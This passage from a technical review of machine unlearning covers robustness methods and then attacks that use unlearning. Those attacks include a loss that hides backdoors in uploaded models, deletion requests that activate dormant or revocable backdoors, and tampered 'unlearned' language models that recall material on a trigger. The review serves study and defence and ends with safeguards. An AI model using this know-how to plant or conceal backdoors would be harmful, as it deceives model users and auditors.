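A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting again from nothing:

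$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student keeps 40% of each weight's value and gains noise at 6% of the usual scale. It then learns from the unlearned model's predictions. A higher α slows relearning but lengthens distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data using 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for 0.01% of the training data.

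That is still a huge amount for a large model, and accuracy falls as well. In the arithmetic experiment, unlearning alone lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. Distillation could stop once the student reached 95% of its teacher's performance, or about 75.5%. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to hazardous knowledge in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance of robustness and accuracy. The researchers suspect they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

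The method makes most sense for developers who already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, because unlearning the behaviour first takes little extra compute.

### Simpler optimisers

Lang and colleagues keep the unlearning loss and change the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates. The usual choice, Adam, uses gradients. A zeroth-order optimiser only measures the loss at nearby points and estimates the slope:

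$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(\theta+\mu u_i)-L(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Each u_i is a random direction, μ is a small distance, and q is the number of directions. On average, these steps lower the loss over a neighbourhood of θ rather than at a single point, so small later changes to the weights should restore less of what the model forgot. The estimates are noisy, so the researchers also tested a hybrid that alternates between Adam and zeroth-order steps.

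The table shows their results for NPO on MUSE. Recall measures word-for-word reproduction of the forget set, at full precision and after 4-bit rounding. The last three columns are for the books.

| Optimiser | Recall, books | Recall, news | Retained knowledge | HellaSwag | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 / 85.3 | 58.4 / 34.2 | 66.9 | 50.0% | – |
| Adam | 0 / 48.5 | 0.9 / 34.0 | 53.7 | 31.0% | 18.9 |
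| Sharpness-aware | 0 / 30.0 | 0 / 19.5 | 35.2 | 29.7% | 35.9 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 / 16.2 | 21.3 / 17.3 | 36.6 | 44.7% | 22.8 |
| Hybrid | 0 / 0 | 8.9 / 8.4 | 54.8 | 28.4% | 21.9 |

The hybrid forgot the books completely, and rounding did not restore any of that knowledge. It took only three minutes longer than Adam. But the model scored 28.4% on HellaSwag and 23.5% on a science test, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from general damage, although it kept as much knowledge on the retain set as the Adam version.

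Lang and colleagues describe zeroth-order training as weaker at forgetting, but its recall of 21.3 on the news articles is almost the same as the 20.8 that *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports for a retrained model. Data deletion aims to match the retrained model, so by that standard Adam's recall of 0.9 is too low.

The researchers also report that zeroth-order and hybrid training resisted relearning better than Adam. After 100 steps of relearning, knowledge of the books returned to 34.8 with Adam and stayed at zero with the hybrid. These figures need some caution because the column they come from may not show relearning throughout. Its entries for the original news model are identical to that model's published 4-bit scores.

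### Training that anticipates relearning

Another approach simulates later changes to the weights during unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for the small weight change δ that best restores the behaviour, then trains the model to forget despite it:

$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\right]$$

The limit ρ sets how large a change the model should withstand. Lang and colleagues describe related methods that simulate an attacker who retrains the model, or that penalise forgetting that wears off during unrelated fine-tuning.

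Sharpness-aware training has had limited success. In the table, it reduced recall after rounding but took about twice as long as Adam and preserved less knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* combined it with NPO, but accuracy on the forgotten questions still rose to 58% after training on other data. Lee and colleagues found that it failed under longer relearning.

For backdoors, Min and colleagues know which direction to guard against, because the backdoored weights are available. Their method, PAM, takes a step from the current weights W back towards the backdoored weights W₀:

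$$\tilde W = W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}$$

PAM computes the gradient there, on clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, and uses it to update W. This pushes the model further from the backdoored weights than ordinary fine-tuning would. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 2.2% after PAM and 4.6% after subsequent retraining, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, ASR reached 7.5% after retraining and clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Exact purification did better on Tiny-ImageNet, with an ASR of 0.9% after retraining and a 2.4-point fall in accuracy.

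### Can't any capable model learn the behaviour again?

One objection to relearning tests is that no model could pass them, because even one that never had the behaviour can learn it. A clean news classifier will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned articles, and a model that has never seen Korean can learn it from Korean text. Relearning alone therefore doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

The reply is to measure the cost of relearning against that of a model that never learned the behaviour. Lee and colleagues do this with a score based on performance P after the same amount of relearning:

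$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Suppose that after relearning, multiplication accuracy is 80% in an ordinary unlearned model, 35% in the UNDO model and 20% in a model trained on filtered data. Then R = (35 − 80)/(20 − 80) = 0.75, so UNDO has closed three-quarters of the gap between the ordinary unlearned model and the model trained on filtered data. The comparison is fair only if the models have similar general ability, since a badly damaged model relearns everything slowly.

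For most large models, nobody has a version trained without the behaviour for comparison. If the model has unlearned separate facts, a developer can retrain it on some of them and test it on the others, as Kaleem did. This works less well for a general tendency such as flattery, because even a model that never flattered anyone could learn to flatter everywhere from a few examples.

The effort of relearning a behaviour, relative to learning it for the first time, also doesn't settle whether a model is safe to release. If a never-taught model could learn a dangerous skill in an hour, even perfect removal would delay an attacker by only an hour. This matters most when anyone can download and retrain the weights. If a company runs the model itself and doesn't let users fine-tune it, suppression may be enough against casual misuse, provided the company tests the exact version it deploys, after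 any rounding of the weights and further training.

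## How can unlearning be used to implant a backdoor?

An attacker who trains a model can add an unlearning loss, which may help hide a backdoor from accuracy tests. An attacker who only supplies data can ask the model's owner to delete some of it, choosing the deletions so that unlearning creates or activates a backdoor. On small image classifiers, such requests have raised attack success rates from about 10% to almost 90%. A dishonest provider can also tamper with the unlearning and release a language model that seems to have forgotten a book but recites it when a trigger appears.

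In the attacks described here, the attacker chooses what the model will do. Unlearning can also go wrong without an attacker, as when words from the forget set appear in a harmless question and disrupt the model's answer.

### An unlearning loss in the attacker's own training

Many developers download from public repositories either a finished model or a small file of added weights that adapts a model to one task. In *Forget the Unneeded*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who takes a clean model, plants a backdoor and uploads the result as a strong model for some task. They assume the attacker has very little data for that task, as might be the case if it involves hospital records.

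Scarce data makes a backdoor harder to hide. A model that sees only a few poisoned examples may link the attacker's answer to ordinary words that happened to appear near the trigger. It then gives that answer to inputs without the trigger, which lowers clean accuracy and could make users suspicious. Yang and colleagues designed their method, BCU, to avoid this problem.

BCU compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the clean original. Let x be a clean text and x′ the same text with the trigger, and let p and p₀ be the predictions of the new and original models. The central part of the loss is

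$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task+backdoor}} + \alpha\, e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p(x')\,\|\,p_0(x'))} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p_0(x))$$

- The cross-entropy term teaches the model the correct answers to clean texts and the attacker's answer to triggered ones.
- The exponential is the unlearning term. It equals 1 when the two models agree on a triggered text and approaches zero as they move apart, so minimising it drives the new model away from the original's answer.
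- The last term is a retain loss that holds predictions on clean texts near the original's.

A further contrastive term similarly keeps the internal activations close to the original model's on clean texts and pushes them away on triggered ones.

The exponential acts as a brake, much like the weighting factor in NPO. Its gradient is

$$\nabla e^{-\mathrm{KL}} = -e^{-\mathrm{KL}}\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}$$

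so the factor e^(−KL) shrinks as the predictions separate. At a divergence of 3, only 5% of the push remains. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this term is bounded.

BCU makes the model unlearn the original model's answers to triggered texts, which are usually correct because the original model has no backdoor. DUP, by Hu and colleagues, uses almost the same loss to defend against backdoors. Its frozen copy contains the backdoor, so moving away from that copy weakens the backdoor. An auditor who finds an unlearning loss in training code therefore needs to know more than the formula to tell whether it repairs the model or attacks it, including which model served as the reference and which inputs made up the forget set.

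### Does the forgetting protect clean accuracy?

Yang and colleagues tested BCU on six text classification tasks with the language models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The attack success rate was above 99% in every case, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. With Llama 2, the largest fall was 1.2 points.

The table shows the results of adding the parts of the loss separately on GPT-J. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, Twitter is a set of posts for detecting abuse, and MR is a set of film reviews. Each cell gives the ASR and the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points.

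| Parts of the loss | QNLI | Twitter | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and backdoor only | 77.5% / 5.15 | 97.3% / 6.30 | 94.1% / 2.25 |
| With unlearning and retain terms | 88.8% / 0.54 | 98.6% / 0.50 | 97.0% / 0.00 |
| With contrastive term | 99.8% / 0.97 | 100% / 0.55 | 98.8% / 0.35 |
| With all of these | 99.8% / 0.30 | 100% / 0.10 | 100% / 0.15 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement in clean accuracy to the unlearning term, which they say removes the false links between ordinary words and the attacker's answer. Their experiment can't establish this because it adds the unlearning and retain terms together.

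The retain term is the more likely cause, since it directly penalises changes on clean texts. The unlearning term applies only to triggered texts, where it mostly pushes the model in the same direction as the backdoor's training loss, so it seems better suited to raising the ASR than to protecting clean accuracy. The contrastive term, which also keeps the model close to the original on clean texts, recovered most of the lost accuracy by itself. Adding the unlearning and retain terms one at a time would show which one is responsible. Researchers could also count how often the model gives the attacker's answer on clean texts, the specific error that forgetting should prevent.

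The comparison's starting point is also slightly uncertain. Its first row matches the paper's results for PPT, an older attack, on QNLI and Twitter, but on MR the row shows a loss of 2.25 points, while the paper reports 5.80 for PPT.

Attackers can hide a backdoor well without unlearning. BadEdit, an attack that edits a model's weights directly, lowered GPT-J's clean accuracy by 0.12 to 1.00 points in the same tests and succeeded at least 93% of the time. BCU did a little better, but the tests used small classification tasks and models from 2019 to 2024. Yang and colleagues didn't test BCU against any defence, and their results don't show whether an unlearning term would help to hide a backdoor in a chatbot that writes long answers.

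The results show that an accuracy test reveals little about whether a model has a backdoor. On AG News, the dataset behind the news classifier example, BCU lowered GPT-J's clean accuracy from 93.75% to 93.52%, and the trigger worked every time. If a developer tests such a model on 1,000 articles, chance alone gives her result a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, so she couldn't reliably detect a 0.23-point fall even if she knew the original model's exact accuracy. The uploader could also truthfully advertise the model's high accuracy.

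### Deletion requests that create or activate a backdoor

Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask companies to erase their data. In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether somebody could attack an image classifier through such requests. Their attacker supplies part of the training set and later asks the company to delete some of those pictures, but can't interfere with training or edit the weights. In the main tests, the attacker knows the model and the unlearning method.

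In one version of the attack, all the attacker's images are genuine and correctly labelled. The company uses a step of gradient ascent to unlearn the images the attacker selects, and each image changes the weights in a slightly different direction. The attacker searches simultaneously for a faint pattern and a group of images whose combined effect on the weights makes the model respond to that pattern.

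An attacker who had supplied 10% of CIFAR-10's training images reached an attack success rate of 72.3% by having the company delete 2.1% of the training set. Clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 87.1%. An attacker with half of the training data reached a success rate of 92.3%, but clean accuracy fell to 78.9%.

Liu and colleagues compared this attack with random deletions and a random pattern, which succeeded about 2% of the time. Because the comparison changes both the deletions and the pattern, part of the 72.3% may come from the pattern alone, acting as an adversarial perturbation. Testing the same pattern on the model before the deletions would separate the two effects. The deletions probably contribute something, since the ASR rose when the company unlearned the pictures more strongly. But stronger unlearning also damages the model, and that damage alone may make it easier to fool.

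The evidence is clearer when the attacker poisons a few training pictures in advance with a trigger of their choice. In one test, this trigger worked 37.4% of the time after training. Well-chosen deletions raised this rate to 58.4% for an attacker with 10% of the training data and to 86.3% for one with half of it. With the same trigger, deleting the same number of the attacker's pictures at random lowered the rate to 31.2% and 26.7% respectively, so the increase depended on which pictures were deleted.

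#### Dormant backdoors

Later attacks suppress the backdoor at first, because one that already works a third of the time might attract attention before the attacker is ready. The attacker supplies some examples that link the trigger to the target class and others, often called camouflage, that counteract the link. Deleting the camouflage leaves nothing to counteract the first group.

Suppose that, in the news classifier, one group of examples makes the trigger add 5 to the "Sports" logit and the camouflage makes it subtract 5. If an article about interest rates has a 2% probability of Sports, adding the trigger leaves it at 2%. If unlearning then removes only the subtraction, the trigger raises the probability to 75%. Before unlearning, the backdoor was suppressed rather than removed, which is the distinction relearning tests are designed to detect, but here the attacker arranged the suppression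 deliberately.

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) calls an attack of this type "on-demand" because the attacker uses deletion requests to activate the backdoor. *ReVeil* (2025) presents another concealed backdoor that uses unlearning. *BadFU* (2025) extends such attacks to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) summarises a federated attack in which camouflage hides the backdoor during training and legitimate deletion requests reactivate it.

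*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) imposes stricter rules on the attacker. Every picture must keep its correct label, and the attacker may request deletion only of pictures they supplied and the company used in training. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 12.7% before the request and 87.9% after the company had unlearned 250 of the 50,000 training pictures. Without camouflage, the backdoor was already visible after training, with an ASR of 61.7%, and unlearning raised it only to 69.4%.

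The attack also works against exact unlearning, so making unlearning more accurate does not prevent it. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack with the sharding method of Bourtoule and colleagues, the ASR rose from 8.9% to 89.0%. The method correctly produced a model trained without the unlearned pictures, but the pictures that implant the backdoor were still in the training data.

#### Requests that contain only unaltered pictures

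*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes UNCLEAN, an attack designed to evade a company that checks deletion requests for odd-looking pictures. The attacker poisons some training pictures but asks the company to delete only unaltered ones. The poisoned pictures come from the target class and from other classes, and all keep their correct labels, so the model gets conflicting evidence about which class the trigger indicates. Unlearning the clean pictures weakens the trigger's links to the other classes and leaves its link to the target class.

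On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 28.3% to between 78.2% and 92.7%, depending on which of five unlearning methods the company used. Zhao and colleagues, who compared UNCLEAN with their own attack, found a smaller rise with gradient ascent, from 22.8% to 41.7%. The two papers used different training set-ups, and Arazzi and colleagues' classifier was much less accurate to begin with.

The table compares the main results on CIFAR-10. In the rows for Liu and colleagues, the attacker has 10% of the training data. Clean accuracy for Arazzi and colleagues is measured only on the data the model was supposed to retain. The attack in the last row has the opposite aim, to make a working backdoor disappear.

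| Attack | Unlearning method | ASR before and after request | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, no poisoned data | Gradient ascent | not reported / 72.3% | 91.0% / 87.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, some poisoned data | Gradient ascent | 37.4% / 58.4% | 90.8% / 86.1% |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 28.3% / 78.6% | 70.8% / 66.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 12.7% / 87.9% | 93.4% / 83.2% |
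| Zhao and colleagues | Exact (sharding) | 8.9% / 89.0% | 91.4% / 90.8% |
| Song and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 98.4% / 25.1% | 94.3% / 90.1% |

### Backdoors that an attacker can withdraw

After using a backdoor, an attacker may want to remove it before anybody inspects the model. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a backdoor designed for this a revocable backdoor. They optimise a trigger that works after training but stops working once the company unlearns some of the poisoned pictures. These two goals conflict, so the researchers use PCGrad's gradient projection to reduce the conflict.

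On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 25.1% when the company used gradient ascent. It fell to 4.4% with UnrollSGD, which estimates what the deleted images contributed to training and reverses it, but clean accuracy also dropped from 94.3% to 82.9%.

Song and colleagues describe the removal as thorough, which is too strong for a trigger that still works a quarter of the time. Their method also improves on ordinary backdoors by less than the headline figures suggest, because much of the drop in attack success rate (ASR) happens without any special design. When they requested deletions after COMBAT, an existing attack, its ASR fell from 98.5% to 46.0% with gradient ascent and to 17.6% with UnrollSGD.

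The attacker's request also covers only about a tenth of the poisoned pictures. The rest stay in the company's training data, where an investigator could still look for them. If the company retrained the model from that data, the backdoor would probably come back. Song and colleagues tested only approximate unlearning, so their results don't show that an attacker could withdraw a backdoor from a service that uses exact unlearning.

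### Tampered unlearning in language models

In the attacks described so far, the attacker misuses a service run by an honest company. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest provider who takes an open language model, claims to have unlearned certain material and publishes the result. The provider tampers with the training so that the model forgets the material in ordinary use but still gives its old answers when a trigger appears.

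The table compares the original models with honestly unlearned models and with tampered ones. The first three rows use the MUSE benchmark, and the last uses WMDP.

| Test and unlearning method | Original | Honest unlearning | Tampered, without trigger | Tampered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, word-for-word recall (NPO) | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Books, factual knowledge (NPO) | 45.8 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
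| News, word-for-word recall (NPO) | 56.3 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 40.7 |
| Hazardous biology, accuracy (RMU) | 67.1% | 30.5% | 31.6% | 58.1% |

The tampered models would pass a standard forgetting test. On the news articles, the tampered model appears to have forgotten more than the model unlearned without tampering. With the trigger, the tampered model knows more about the books than the original model, presumably because the tampering included more training on them.

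The attack was weaker with NPO on the biology questions, where the trigger raised accuracy only from 29.1% to 38.7%. In the RMU experiment, tampering also lowered MMLU accuracy, from 57.5% after honest unlearning to 54.0%. A user would notice the difference only if she had an honestly unlearned version for comparison.

Relearning tests are unlikely to expose the deception. They could show that the model still contains the books, but most models unlearned in good faith also relearn quickly, so fast relearning wouldn't distinguish tampering from ordinary suppression.

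Shang and colleagues partly disabled their own trigger by blocking the model's attention to a few tokens the trigger relied on. Word-for-word recall of the books fell from 90.7 to 0.1, but the triggered knowledge score fell only from 55.5 to 40.8, still well above the honest model's 23.9. The block also undid some of the forgetting, as the knowledge score without the trigger rose from 24.4 to 32.9. The experiment helps to explain how the backdoor works, but it is not yet a reliable repair.

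### Safeguards for an unlearning service

A company can't refuse all deletion requests, because the law requires it to honour many of them. But it can check what people ask it to delete, what each update does to the model, and where its models and data come from. The experiments give some evidence about each of these safeguards, but much of it comes from tests run by the people who designed the attacks.

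#### Vetting requests

Before acting on an unlearning request, a company should confirm that the requester supplied the records and that the model was trained on them. It should also have a person check the labels, since some earlier dormant backdoors, including ReVeil according to Zhao and colleagues, depend on mislabelled examples that a reviewer could spot.

Such rules exclude some attacks but don't weaken the remaining ones much. The original version of UNCLEAN requests deletion of clean counterparts of the poisoned pictures, which the company may not have trained on. Zhao and colleagues tested a version that could request deletion only of real training records. With gradient ascent, the restricted version's ASR after unlearning was 39.5%, compared with 41.7% for the original. It was 76.7% compared with 83.5% with sharding, and 52.3% compared with 47.4% with PUMA, a method that reweights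 the remaining data.

Inspecting the pictures in a request is of limited use when all of them are genuine. Arazzi and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that no defence can fully prevent this kind of attack. Their attack still leaves poisoned pictures in the training set, so a company that finds nothing wrong with a request can search the requester's other contributions.

Limiting how much data one person can supply should also help. In Liu and colleagues' attack without poisoned data, increasing the attacker's share from 10% to 50% raised the ASR by 20 points. However, an attacker can open several accounts, and a limit on the size of deletion requests would have to be very strict, because Zhao and colleagues needed to delete only 0.5% of the training set.

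Combining many people's requests in one update offers limited protection. When 60% of the deleted pictures came from harmless users, Liu and colleagues' attack still succeeded about 75% of the time.

#### Comparing the model before and after each update

Clean accuracy is the simplest measure to compare, but it does not reliably reveal the attack. Zhao and colleagues' attack lowered it by only 0.6 points under exact unlearning. Under gradient ascent it fell by 10 points, but they found a comparable fall when they deleted the same number of ordinary pictures, so the damage came mostly from the unlearning method.

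A better test would compare the requested update with random deletions. Before deploying the update, the company could make several trial updates that each delete the same number of records from a randomly chosen contributor. It would then check whether the requested update changes the model unusually, for example by making it much easier for a small pattern to push inputs into one class. With 19 trials, a harmless request that resembled the trial deletions would give the most extreme of the 20 results only one time in 20. A service with thousands of requests would need more trials to avoid constant false alarms. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that comparison with random deletions can help even when the company measures only accuracy. When the attacker held half of the data, accuracy was 78.9% after the malicious deletions and 85.2% after random ones.

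Comparing two versions of the model over time has an advantage over inspecting one, because a dormant backdoor appears between versions and a revocable one disappears. The company has to keep the earlier version until the comparison is done, which conflicts with the purpose of deletion because that version still carries the influence of the deleted data. A short retention period with tightly restricted access would be a reasonable compromise where the law allows it. The experiments in these papers measure what the attacks do to the model, but they don't test this procedure as a defence.

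#### Repeating backdoor scans

Scanning a model for backdoors before a deletion request reveals little about whether it will have one afterwards. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the model shows hardly any backdoor behaviour until the request arrives. They also tested fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. Before the request, there was little backdoor behaviour for fine-pruning to remove. Afterwards, the attack success rate stayed high until pruning had removed so many neurons that clean accuracy fell sharply too.

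Arazzi and colleagues applied three defences during training and then ran the unlearning attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) after unlearning was 92.7% without a defence, 87.7% with Neural Cleanse, and 88.6% with Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the part of each picture that determines the model's answer. Neural Cleanse never identified the true target. I-BAU lowered the ASR the most, to 59.4%, but across four datasets the ASR with I-BAU was still between 56.9% and 71.0%.

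Scanning the training data also had limited success. Liu and colleagues tried two methods for finding their poisoned pictures, including anti-backdoor learning, and the attack success rate stayed high after both. This makes sense for anti-backdoor learning, which relies on a strong backdoor forming early in training, because the attacker had deliberately kept the backdoor weak.

These results support scanning again after every update, when the backdoor is active and should be easier to find. Arazzi and colleagues applied their defences only before the deletion, so it is unclear how much easier. If the backdoor is revocable, an attacker who knows when a scan will take place can withdraw it from the weights beforehand, and even a perfect scan would miss it. Song and colleagues instead recommend continuous monitoring and audits of behaviour logs, though they don't measure how well either works.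 A log of suspicious predictions would still be useful after the backdoor had been withdrawn.

#### Checking provenance

Provenance checks establish who made a model or supplied a record and what has happened to it since. They are the most direct defence against BCU, in which the attacker relies on people downloading an altered model from someone other than its original developer. A user can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the developer published.

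But she has to check every file, because BCU leaves the language model's own weights unchanged and puts the backdoor in a small set of added prompt weights. If she checked only the main model, it would pass the check, and she would miss the backdoor in the small file that came with it.

A fingerprint confirms only that a file is the one the provider released, so it doesn't help when the provider is the attacker, as in Shang and colleagues' experiments. Shang and colleagues advise providers to test whether forgotten material returns when triggers are present, and to publish the triggers they tried. This can catch careless mistakes, but a dishonest provider can leave out the trigger that works, and an outside tester has to guess it. Users who depend on the forgetting could instead obtain the original model and run the unlearning themselves, or pay an independent organisation to do so.

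For a company that trains on contributed data, provenance means recording who supplied each example, which training runs used it and who later asked to delete it. If a backdoor appears after an update, the company can use the deletion request to find the same person's remaining examples, remove them and retrain. The company has to keep the record after the deletion, but the record can hold an account number, a date and a fingerprint of each deleted file instead of the file itself.
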